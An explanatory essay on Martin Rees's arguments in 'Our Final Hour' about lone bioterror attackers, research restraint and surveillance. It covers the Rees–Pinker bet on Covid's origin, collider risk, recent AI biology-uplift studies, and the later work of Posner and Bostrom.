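# Martin Rees's case for research restraint and reduced privacy in "Our Final Hour"

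## The book and its prediction about lone attackers

Martin Rees's *Our Final Hour* (2003) is a book for general readers about disasters that could befall civilization before 2100. Rees, a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge, held the honorary title of Astronomer Royal and later became president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Unlike his earlier popular books, which were about the universe, this one covers nuclear war, asteroid impacts, environmental damage, physics experiments that go wrong and self-replicating machines. Biological hazards alarmed him most, and he expected them to come more from individuals and small groups than from states. This led him to two uncomfortable remedies, holding back some research and accepting far more surveillance.

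Rees originally titled the book *Our Final Century?*. He recalled in *The world in 2050 and beyond* (Rees, 2014) that his British publisher removed the question mark and his American publisher changed "Century" to "Hour". The British edition came out on 1 May 2003, about twenty months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed them, and reviewers read it in light of those events. In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, the former diplomat Crispin Tickell (2003) cited September 2001 as a demonstration of what small groups could do to an industrial society, though he was otherwise sceptical of the book. The Independent's review from the same year, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, also cited the school shootings at Columbine and Dunblane.

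Rees called the deliberate release of a dangerous organism bioterror, and an accidental release with the same effect bioerror. Both can arise from dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm. In *Wagering on catastrophe*, written with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Rees (2021) gives the example of two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, that made a bird flu virus more transmissible in 2011. The experimenters wanted to stay ahead of natural mutations so that vaccines would be ready in time. Their critics feared that such a virus could escape or that a terrorist could release it. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the book, Rees said that scientists cannot predict how others will apply their discoveries, so society cannot avoid the risks without giving up the benefits.

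### The argument from individual power

Rees began by contrasting biotechnology and cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear weapon takes large, conspicuous, special-purpose equipment, which other governments have a fair chance of noticing. Biotechnology needs only small-scale equipment that is also used for ordinary medical work, and an attack on computer networks needs even less. Rees has continued to make this contrast ever since, warning on the podcast Keen On America that people can engineer dangerous pathogens in small laboratories that nobody monitors.

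If the equipment is modest, more people will be able to misuse it as costs fall and methods spread. The first draft of the human genome took an international project and $3 billion; twenty years later, sequencing a genome cost less than $1,000. Rees expected that by 2020 "thousands – even millions – of people" would be capable of causing a biological catastrophe. He also doubted that regulation could limit that number, because he thought governments would enforce it worldwide about as effectively as they enforce drug laws.

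Some of these people will be malicious and others careless. Rees told Vision that a small fraction of people had always wished for mass destruction, but the damage any of them could do had been limited. He feared loners more than organized terrorists. Nobody can foresee where a released pathogen will spread, which ought to deter governments and groups with definite political aims, but not a loner who thinks the planet has too many people and does not mind which of them die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called such actors the "apocalyptic residual".

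The last step in Rees's argument is that one attacker may be enough, because modern societies are so interconnected and have so little spare capacity. In 2014 he noted that English villages kept functioning after the Black Death killed half their inhabitants, and argued that a modern society could break down once its hospitals overflowed, at a fatality rate well below one percent.

Rees (2003) described the extreme case in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, a newspaper summary of the book. With "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", one person's irrational act or simple mistake could kill everyone. He conceded that the world might never reach that point, just as nobody can build a very high house of cards. Long before technology became that powerful, millions of people would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day. News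 coverage would magnify each one, everyone would know that the next could not be prevented, and society would corrode and regress. This second prediction is more modest and easier to believe because it requires no weapon that could kill everyone, though it does require attacks to be frequent.

### How the numbers work

The frequency of such attacks depends on how small chances add up over many people. Suppose that N people have the means to cause a disaster, and that each has the same chance p of doing so in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year (invented figures, not Rees's), the chance of at least one attack in a given year would be about 63 percent. With a thousand people and the same p, it would be 0.1 percent, or roughly 9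 percent over the whole period from 2003 to 2100. At this p, Rees's "thousands – even millions" therefore ranges from a remote danger to about one attack a year.

The result depends on Np, the expected number of attacks per year. The example holds p fixed while N grows a thousandfold, which is the assumption most open to doubt. The first people to gain the means are trained biologists with careers and colleagues, who may be less inclined to mass murder than the general public. We would need evidence from outside the formula to know whether the next million people would be more or less dangerous per head.

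The example also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If nine in ten fail, the yearly chance falls from 63 percent to just under 10 percent. It also assumes that attackers act independently. If they come in groups of ten, as members of a sect might, the same number of people produces a tenth as many attacks, and the yearly chance again falls to just under 10 percent. Accidents follow the same formula with a different p, which could be much higher because an accident needs no motive. Of Rees's two remedies, holding back research would keep N down, and surveillance would stop attempts before they succeeded.

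### The fifty-fifty estimate

The book's best-known estimate is much broader. In a sentence Tickell quotes, Rees put the odds at "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive to the end of the century. The estimate concerns civilization, but many people have reported it as a forecast about the species. In *Worst possible scenarios*, a *Spectator* article, King (2003) wrote that Rees gave humankind no more than an even chance of lasting another hundred years. The American publisher also described humanity as having "a mere 50/50 chance of surviving the next century", and the British subtitle that Tickell cites, *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, must have encouraged the mistake. Rees told Vision that he meant an even chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He thought it unlikely that everyone would die.

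Tickell doubted even the milder claim. He noted that earlier forecasts of apocalypse had failed, and he had greater faith than Rees in "human ingenuity and good sense, at least once the problems are recognised". That last condition considerably weakens his objection in the case of lone attackers, because the first sign of the problem might be the catastrophe itself.

The Independent's reviewer called the estimate "pretty much guesswork", which seems fair. Rees combined war, environmental damage, accident and terror in one figure, so readers can't tell how much of the danger he attributed to individuals. The years since 2003 also provide little evidence for or against the estimate. An even chance of disaster over ninety-seven years corresponds to a steady risk of about 0.7 percent a year, and at that rate the chance of going twenty-three years without such a disaster is around 85 percent.

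### The bet with Steven Pinker

Rees also made a seemingly testable prediction. In 2002, on Long Bets, a public register of long-range wagers, he predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. *Better Long* (Ostertag, 2020) gives the rules for counting them. The figure would be the highest one issued by the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or a British health authority. It should ideally include victims who needed hospital treatment and exclude indirect deaths. Including hospitalized victims makes the threshold much easier to reach than a million deaths.

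The Independent reported in 2003 that Rees had staked $1,000, but the bet that Pinker accepted in 2017 was for $400, with the winnings going to charity. Pinker had written two books on the historical decline of violence, poverty and disease, and he thought that prophets of doom had an undeserved reputation for seriousness. He argued mainly from base rates that an extreme and specific kind of event is unlikely if it has never happened before. He added that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. In the formula's terms, he thought Np was tiny. Rees replied that rare extreme events account for most of the total risk in this field, so a long run of good years offers little reassurance. He also said that he fervently hoped to lose.

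Covid-19 easily passed the threshold. Confirmed deaths alone had reached half a million by the middle of 2020, with about 1.4 million more in the second half of the year. Rees had worded the prediction to exclude natural pandemics, so the bet depended on where the virus came from. Rees had won if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began and where an institute was studying bat coronaviruses, because that would be a bioerror; Pinker had won if it passed naturally from an animal to people. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but the two men immediately agreed to wait for better evidence.

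In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took this criterion from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). The question resolved as "No", so Pinker won under those terms.

It was a poor test of the facts. The science writer Matt Ridley, who believes that the virus came from a laboratory, went through the list a few weeks before the deadline. Most of the agencies had expressed no view either way, and one no longer existed. Ridley (2024), in *Wuhan wager*, had already concluded that Rees deserved to win. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter in reply, accepted the point and granted that his victory left the scientific question open, but defended the need for a fixed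 criterion and a deadline. By then he had told Ridley that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees thought that the odds had tilted the same way, so both men leaned towards the explanation under which Rees should have won.

Later evidence has not brought agreement. In January 2025 the CIA judged a leak likely, but with low confidence and, according to the American Society for Clinical Pathology's news summary *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025), without new intelligence. The agency still considered both origins plausible, Fortune (2025) reported. That June, the WHO's scientific advisory group favored an animal origin. In *COVID’s origins*, an article on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's site, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that certainty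 would require more data.

In 2026 opinion moved somewhat towards a laboratory origin. Turley (2026) reports in *This is Going to Surprise Some People* that Ashish Jha, who had coordinated the Biden White House's response to Covid-19, called a leak the most likely explanation. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, calculated odds strongly favouring a research origin, using evidence such as the type of virus, the city of the first outbreak and the lack of known earlier hosts. Jha's change of mind is one informed person's judgement. Weissman's calculation is more explicit, but its result depends on how probable each of those facts would be under either account, and much of the dispute among specialists is about those probabilities.

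A proven leak would show that an accident in biological research can cause a global disaster, which is Rees's case for taking bioerror seriously, but it would show little about the lone attackers in his prediction. The Wuhan institute is a state laboratory with professional staff, whereas the reasoning Rees entered on the register was largely about "individual weirdos" with the mentality of people who write computer viruses.

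### Whether individuals have gained this power

Few deliberate biological attacks are on record, and most ran into difficulty. The best-known case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that in the early 1990s had a great deal of money, trained scientists among its members and several years in which the police largely left it alone. Members went to Africa to look for the Ebola virus and, as King recounts from Rees's book, came back without it. The sect also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, but no one is known to have fallen ill. Despite its money, staff and intent, it lacked competence with living organisms. It killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 only after turning to a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. King wrote that by 2003 such a group could simply have made Ebola in a home laboratory with materials bought over the internet, but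 no group is known to have done anything like this.

The anthrax letters of 2001 fit Rees's picture better. Someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people and making seventeen others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a single person can carry out a biological attack and go unidentified for years. The case supports Rees's fear of the individual, but Ivins had decades of experience and worked in a government laboratory, which suggests that N is roughly the number of experienced specialists with access to dangerous organisms.

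N would grow quickly if something could replace specialist training, and since 2023 or so the leading candidate has been AI. The models do very well on written tests. In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22 percent of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. Early in 2026 Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it.

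In hands-on laboratory work, however, AI models have not clearly helped novices so far. In the summer of 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks resembling the steps of work with viruses. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the margin of error included no gain.

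N depends on how many people complete every step. If the steps were independent, a 1.4-fold gain at each of five steps in a row would multiply the number of finishers more than fivefold. The trial showed no such increase, but so few people in either group finished that it could not have detected a modest one. It also tested models from mid-2025, and those available at the end of 2026 are considerably more capable.

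## What Rees proposed: holding back research and giving up privacy

*Our Final Hour* offers no detailed programme. The relevant chapters are "Perpetrators and palliatives" and "Slowing science down?". Rees considered a general slowing of science, as the second title suggests, but rejected it. He urged caution about any experiment with even a small chance of catastrophe, and wanted the public to have a say in such decisions. He also thought much more intrusive surveillance might become necessary.

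The South China Morning Post reviewer wrote that Rees considered the untrammelled pursuit of science dangerous, while Universe Today's *Book Review* reported that he did not argue for slowing it down. Both readings are defensible, because Rees wanted scientists to hold back from particular experiments but did not want science as a whole to slow down. In *Welcome to the World's Final Century!* (2003), he told Newsweek's Brian Braiker that going slow was "probably not feasible and not even desirable".

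### Moratoria, regulation and secrecy

The usual model for research restraint is the February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, in California. In 1973, scientists who were splicing together DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA) had asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards. In July 1974 a committee of the academy publicly called for a halt to a large class of these experiments, and researchers complied. According to the Center for Genetics and Society site, scientists had never before imposed such a moratorium on their own basic research. At Asilomar, about 150 scientists and physicians agreed on how work could resume. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

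Rees acknowledged to La Stampa (2005) that the fears proved exaggerated, but he still admired the biologists for acting responsibly. He doubted that anyone could repeat their success, and Physics Today's *Martin Rees* (2006) reports his warning that voluntary moratoria would be harder to achieve. He later explained to the Academy of Achievement that far more countries now do this research, and that in 1975 there was no biotech industry to apply commercial pressure. The organizers had also kept the agenda narrow. An article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports a consensus that the meeting succeeded only because it dealt with safety and left wider ethical questions alone.

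International regulation would replace voluntary agreement with law. Rees supports rules but, as his comparison with drug laws implies, expects people to break them. In *On the Future*, first published in 2018, Rees (2021) wrote that "whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere." Inspectors would also find misuse harder to spot than a nuclear plant. In the preface to the 2021 edition, he nevertheless asked whether nations should yield more sovereignty to bodies like the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

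The comparison with drug laws seems too pessimistic when applied to professional scientists. Unlike drug dealers, virologists depend on employers, funders and journals that can insist on rules. If most of the people able to cause a biological disaster are still trained specialists, rules for specialists cover most of the present danger. They would be much less effective if the skills spread to amateurs.

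Another option is to limit open access to results. GMWatch (2003), a campaign group critical of genetic engineering, reposted a review according to which Rees posed "hard questions" about whether scientists should forsake some research and even restrict the sharing of information. That wording suggests that he raised the idea without endorsing it. He was similarly noncommittal in *On the Future* about a Canadian group that had synthesized horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published the work in 2018. He wrote that some critics thought the research itself unjustified, while others objected only to its publication. He felt more strongly about military research in absolute secrecy, which he told La Stampa was "very disquieting" because it ruled out democratic debate. Limiting access to results raises a similar problem, since outsiders can hardly scrutinize experiments they are not allowed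 to read about.

In the same interview, Rees was asked about American plans, after the 2001 attacks, to double the number of laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens. He called this "a very bad trend" because it would increase the number of people with the expertise to create new viruses, and he cited the anthrax letters as an example of the danger. His answer implies a more practical suggestion, though he did not present it as one. Training fewer people to handle such organisms would require no forecast of future discoveries, and one government could do it alone.

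### The Brookhaven collider and the question of who decides

Rees also wanted outside scrutiny of experiments that carry a tiny chance of unlimited disaster. His main example was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which was built to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light and recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. Some physicists wondered whether a collision could produce a black hole that would swallow its surroundings. Others considered strangelets, hypothetical lumps of compressed matter that might convert everything they touched, leaving the Earth as a sphere about a hundred metres across. The most extreme possibility was that a collision would push empty space into a different state, much as a speck of dust can make supercooled water freeze, and that the change would spread through the universe.

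After a July 1999 newspaper story caused a public scare, the laboratory's director, John Marburger, announced that scientists had examined the matter and found "no chance" of disaster, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*. The laboratory's expert panel was more careful. In *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC*, the panel expressed the danger as p, the probability of a single catastrophic event during the collider's planned ten years, or about 200 billion gold collisions. It did not try to decide how large a p would be acceptable.

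The case for safety relied on similar collisions that occur naturally. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with one another and with stars for billions of years, often at higher energies than any accelerator can reach. If such collisions could destroy stars or tear space apart, astronomers would see the damage. Because they see none, they can put an upper limit on the risk from each collision, then multiply it by the number of collisions in the machine to get an upper limit for the whole experiment. Rees had helped develop the argument for the stability of space. Using similar reasoning about strangelets, Arnon Dar and colleagues calculated in 1999 that the risk from running RHIC for ten years was below about one in 50 million.

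How reassuring this limit is depends on how much risk is acceptable. With six billion people alive at the time, a one in 50 million chance that everyone dies corresponds to 120 expected deaths, before counting any future generations. The true risk could be far below the limit, or zero. In *On the Future*, Rees wrote that some people would accept odds of ten million to one, roughly the chance that a devastating asteroid hits the Earth in a given year. The public might reasonably demand a billion to one, or even a trillion to one, if the purpose was only to satisfy physicists' curiosity. The 1999 limit is low enough to meet the ten-million-to-one standard but twenty times too high for a billion to one.

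It is also hard to justify a calculated risk as small as one in 50 million if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the safety argument contains a serious mistake. Rees wrote that he would feel uncomfortable assuring a congressional committee that his chance of being wrong was below one in a billion. But he also guessed that a benefit as large as a new source of energy, though very unlikely to come from the collider, was much more likely than universal doom. That would favour going ahead, except that nobody can quantify either chance. He called the downside of refusing permission "the hidden cost of saying no".

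Rees wrote that these scenarios raise "in extreme form" the question of who should decide. The physicist Robert Park, who quoted the passage in *End of the world?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), considered this the most important question in the book. Rees told La Stampa that scientists should not make such decisions alone. In *On the Best Use of Science to Safeguard Humanity*, a 2018 interview in Quanta Magazine, he added that an exhaustive risk assessment should be obligatory whenever the stakes are this high.

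It would be sensible for physicists to estimate the risk and for people without a stake in the experiment to decide how much is acceptable. At Brookhaven, nobody outside physics made that decision. Critics complained that every member of the panel either planned to work on the collider's experiments or had a deep interest in the data. The laboratory went ahead, and the collider, RHIC, ran from 2000 until early 2026. Its safe operation is little evidence that the procedure was sound, because an experiment with a 1 in 50 million chance of catastrophe would almost always end safely.

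Biology lacks some of the advantages of the collider case. A collider is one expensive machine with a known owner and starting date, so outsiders have time to examine it. Many laboratories can alter a virus, and there may be no natural equivalent of cosmic rays to show that a particular alteration is harmless.

### Two difficulties and Park's objection

Rees admitted that restraint would be hard to enforce and that scientists cannot foresee how others will use their work. He told Newsweek that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting energy from the nucleus as "moonshine" in 1933, twelve years before the first atomic bomb. If the best expert could be so wrong, a committee trying to stop only dangerous research would miss some of it and halt much harmless work.

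Park objected that slowing science would also deprive us of defences. He argued that if HIV had appeared a decade earlier, doctors could not have identified the infection until patients had full-blown AIDS, and the epidemic would have been far worse. Similarly, only recent science would let us try to deflect an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The Covid-19 vaccines strengthen his point, and Rees cited them in 2021 as a reason for technological optimism.

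This is a good argument against slowing all science, which Rees did not propose. It is a weaker argument against stopping a narrow class of experiments, since the methods that identified HIV did not depend on making any virus more dangerous. The two men could agree on speeding up vaccines and diagnostic tests while holding back work that creates new hazards, a policy that Bostrom calls differential technological development. This policy is hard to apply to experiments that might provide both a defence and a weapon.

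### Mirror bacteria and gain-of-function research

Mirror bacteria are one of the easier cases. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses that attack bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

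In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned of this danger in the journal *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, some of which could make useful drugs. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away.

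The call relies less on foresight, because the hazard comes from the organism itself and not from an unexpected later use. Enforcement is also easier for now, because the project would take many specialists, years of work and a lot of money. Few people stand to lose by giving it up. In 2025 a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, recommended a moratorium, but in 2026 restraint still depends on researchers and funders, not a treaty. The main disagreement is about how close to a living cell the research should get. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that would make mirror proteins, could help with drug development, but it would also be a large step towards making the bacterium.

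Gain-of-function research, such as the bird flu experiments of 2011, gives organisms new or stronger properties and is much harder to restrict. The US government stopped funding some of this work in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that went further. It covers "dangerous" gain-of-function research, defined as work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible in ways that could have significant consequences for society. The order ended federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries whose oversight the government considers inadequate. It also paused federally funded work in the United States until the White House science office had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days.

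The office missed that deadline, and laboratories were still waiting for the policy at the start of 2026. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had to decide which projects the definition covered. *Nature* reported in July 2025 that the agency had suspended dozens of studies, including work on tuberculosis. Park's objection applies here, because researchers who want to defeat drug-resistant tuberculosis may need to study how the bacterium becomes resistant.

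The order also shows the reach and limits of a single government's power. Withholding grants can quickly stop research that depends on them, but not work funded privately or work that another country is willing to fund. The order called for officials to draw up a plan to cover research without federal money, an acknowledgment that funding rules alone leave a gap. Rees's pessimism about worldwide enforcement therefore fits gain-of-function research better than mirror bacteria, at least while mirror bacteria remain so difficult to make.

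### Surveillance and the removal of grievances

Restraint cannot remove the knowledge people already have, so Rees also considered how to stop them from using it. Deterrence works best against an opponent who has something to lose and expects to be caught. It held, with some luck, between governments that had cities to protect, but it offers little protection against a loner who is willing to die or believes nobody will trace an outbreak to them. Police also have trouble catching such a person in advance, because they usually start from a crime, an informer or a suspicious purchase. Someone working alone has no accomplices to betray the plan, and the equipment has innocent uses.

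The remaining option is preventive policing, which means monitoring people closely enough to prevent a catastrophic act. The Independent reported that Rees wanted readers to prepare for "the kind of surveillance formerly only imposed in police states", though the comparison may be the reviewer's own. In *Our Final Century*, a review of the British edition, Campbell (2003) described "vastly increased and intrusive surveillance" as Rees's main suggestion. Campbell also wrote that we "may need to accept" it and that Rees seemed ready to contemplate the loss of freedom. Both reviewers describe something people might have to tolerate, which is weaker than a call to build such a system immediately.

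The surveillance would have to be so intrusive because stopping most attacks may not be enough. Suppose the world faces one serious attempt a year on average, as in the earlier example. If the authorities stop nine attempts in ten, the chance of at least one success over a decade is still about 63 percent. To reduce it to one percent, they would have to stop 999 in a thousand. Watching known suspects could hardly achieve that, because many attackers would never have come to anyone's attention. But if attempts are a hundred times rarer, stopping nine in ten is enough to reach the same one percent. The case for near-total surveillance depends heavily on how common such attempts are, which nobody knows.

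Rees also proposed reducing the number of people who want to do harm. The Independent mentions his appeal to narrow the gap between rich and poor, and he told Vision that he hoped society would evolve so that fewer people were disaffected. He added that existing knowledge could remedy the most glaring injustices, such as the unequal distribution of health care. He made a similar point about fifteen years after the book, telling Horgan in the interview *Cosmic Thinker Worries about Ends of Science and Humanity* that it was hard to be optimistic about peace while the gulf in welfare between regions remained so deep.

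Reducing inequality does not require giving up privacy and is worth doing for other reasons. But it looks like weak protection against the attackers Rees fears most. Higher incomes in poor countries would not obviously change the mind of a loner who wants fewer people on the planet. Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case had a secure government job. Even if fairer societies halved the number of attempts, from an average of one a year to one every two years, the chance of at least one in a given year would fall only from 63 to 39 percent. Reducing inequality may work better against organized groups, which can draw recruits and sympathy from a shared grievance.

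### What Rees has said since

Rees has returned to the conflict between freedom, privacy and security many times, in much the same words. He told Philps (2019), in *Astrophysicist Martin Rees*, that the conflict would grow. In the Academy of Achievement interview he still named surveillance as one way to reduce the risk, while conceding that it reduces freedom and privacy. In *Watching the doomsday clock together*, Rees (2017) asked, without answering, whether nations could sustain "effective but non-repressive governance" in the face of such threats.

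In *On the Future*, Rees moved from saying what people may have to accept to predicting "a societal shift towards more intrusion and less privacy". He thought it would meet surprisingly little resistance, because people already share intimate details on Facebook and tolerate security cameras everywhere. This evidence is weaker than he suggested, because Facebook users choose what to post, and a street camera records much less than a system designed to discover what someone is doing in a private laboratory.

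Since 2003, Rees has come to say more about the technologies he wants to speed up, but he still wants scientists to leave some experiments undone. That year he told Newsweek that a general slowdown was undesirable, and told Vision that he hoped we would "underplay those technologies that are most threatening". His position in *On the Future* was very close to this, since he wrote that surviving the century depends on accelerating some technologies but "responsibly restraining others". When he wrote a few pages later that "we don't need to put the brakes on technology", and said the same to Horgan, he was talking about climate change and environmental damage, for which he wants clean energy and other technologies sooner. He later urged biologists not to create potentially devastating pathogens.

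## How Posner and Bostrom extended the argument

Rees never set out a method for deciding how much liberty or research to give up for a given gain in safety. Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, tried to supply one in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). In 2019 Nick Bostrom asked more generally whether civilization, as now organized, could survive every technology it might invent.

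### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

Posner concentrated on four dangers: asteroid impacts, a collider accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. His clearest debt to Rees is a small one, a quotation from *Our Final Hour* explaining how a strangelet might convert the Earth, which Stone (2005) notes in *Anti-Prognostication*. In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review of Posner's book in Issues in Science and Technology, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff traced Posner's gloom to the prospect that more and more people would exploit increasingly powerful science while society's controls failed to keep up. That is nearly Rees's argument about individual power, though Posner could have reached it without him.

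Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the probability of a disaster by the loss it would cause, then compares the result with the cost of prevention. Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophic biological attack, so Posner worked backwards, dividing the government's annual spending on prevention by the size of the loss to find the probability that the spending implies. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) reports that Posner imagined an attack that killed 100 million Americans, valued each life at $7 million, and rounded the total of $700 trillion up to $1 quadrillion to cover other harm. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year on the threat, which implies a probability of two in a million per year. Posner thought the real probability was much higher, and Parson guessed it was between one in 100 and one in 10,000, so both concluded that the country should do more.

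The calculation leaves out whether doing more would help. Parson points out that no spending is justified on a danger that nothing can reduce, however terrible it is, and that if one cheap measure would remove a danger, only that measure is justified.

The results also depend heavily on the value assigned to a life. For risks below one in a million, Posner cut it to $50,000, reasoning that people pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events. Counting six billion people then alive and six billion future ones, he estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion, less than his estimate for the attack on the United States. Jonathan Wiener, in *Book Reviews* (2005), calculated that the living alone would be worth $42 quadrillion at $7 million each.

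Posner's conclusion about the Brookhaven collider depended on the probability of extinction he assumed. He put it at one in ten million per year, found that the costs exceeded the benefits by $100 million, and favoured closing the machine at least temporarily. If he had used the upper limit from a European assessment, one in 500 million, the benefits would have exceeded the costs.

### Civil liberties as a movable balance

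Posner did not try to estimate the cost of the remedies for bioterrorism, which are mostly police powers and limits on research. He relied instead on a view of civil liberties as "the point of balance between security and liberty, with neither entitled to priority", words quoted in a hostile review, Mises Daily's *Posner’s Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006). He had taken this position soon after September 2001. According to FindLaw, he argued that Supreme Court justices had created these rights from brief and obscure constitutional passages, and that it was proper to widen or narrow them as "the balance shifts". Harcourt's *Posner on Civil Liberties* (2007) describes the same reasoning in a later book, where a national emergency changes the weight given to each side.

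Posner thought people might have to "learn to live with" comprehensive surveillance, and WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005) reports that he was open to restricting what foreign students could study and even to using torture. Wiener writes that Posner also proposed an international bioweapons agency and a review of new science projects for catastrophic risk. Stone adds that Posner offered his proposals for discussion and did not call for immediate action.

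This gives Rees's uncomfortable suggestion a legal justification. If a right is only the current balance between liberty and safety, a greater danger can narrow it without violating anyone's rights. But striking that balance requires some estimate of both the danger and the harm to liberty. Posner had no probability for the attack and, as Parson complains, left the harm to liberty out of his calculations. His argument supports doing more about bioterrorism, but gives little help in deciding how much privacy to surrender.

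### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes to luck the fact that people have not yet drawn one, because they have no general policy for avoiding a black ball and cannot put a ball back.

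Bostrom's main illustration changes one fact about physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy, thought of the chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

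Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could not persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If he convinced President Roosevelt, the government might close every physics department. The banned physicists would speculate about the reason, and some would guess correctly. Foreign scientists would make the same discovery independently. Once cities began to explode, governments could confiscate glass and batteries, search homes, pay informers and execute offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order would collapse and factions would fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

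The example shows that nature, rather than any policy, made the bomb difficult to build. It does not show that such an easily made weapon exists. Bostrom accepts this and calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

### The hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition, the present state of the world, has three features:

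- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible to commit acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

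Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is more than 1.2 billion people, and that share is over twice the combined share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction. He wanted to identify an outcome bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic surveillance or world government, and thought that people who distrust both might accept them to prevent a disaster of this size.

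### Type-1 vulnerability

Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability is the closest to Rees's case. It is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would be extremely likely to devastate civilization with it. Bostrom's other types are technologies that give powerful states an incentive to cause mass destruction (Type-2a), that give very many people an incentive to do slightly harmful things that add up to devastation (Type-2b), or that carry a hidden risk of accidental devastation (Type-0).

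Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons in a year. Terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as Type-1. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen in that time that kills billions from a single release, it would count, because one success anywhere would be enough. At the other extreme, no single person with an easily made hydrogen bomb could devastate civilization, but hundreds of people each destroying a city could, even without coordinating or knowing of one another.

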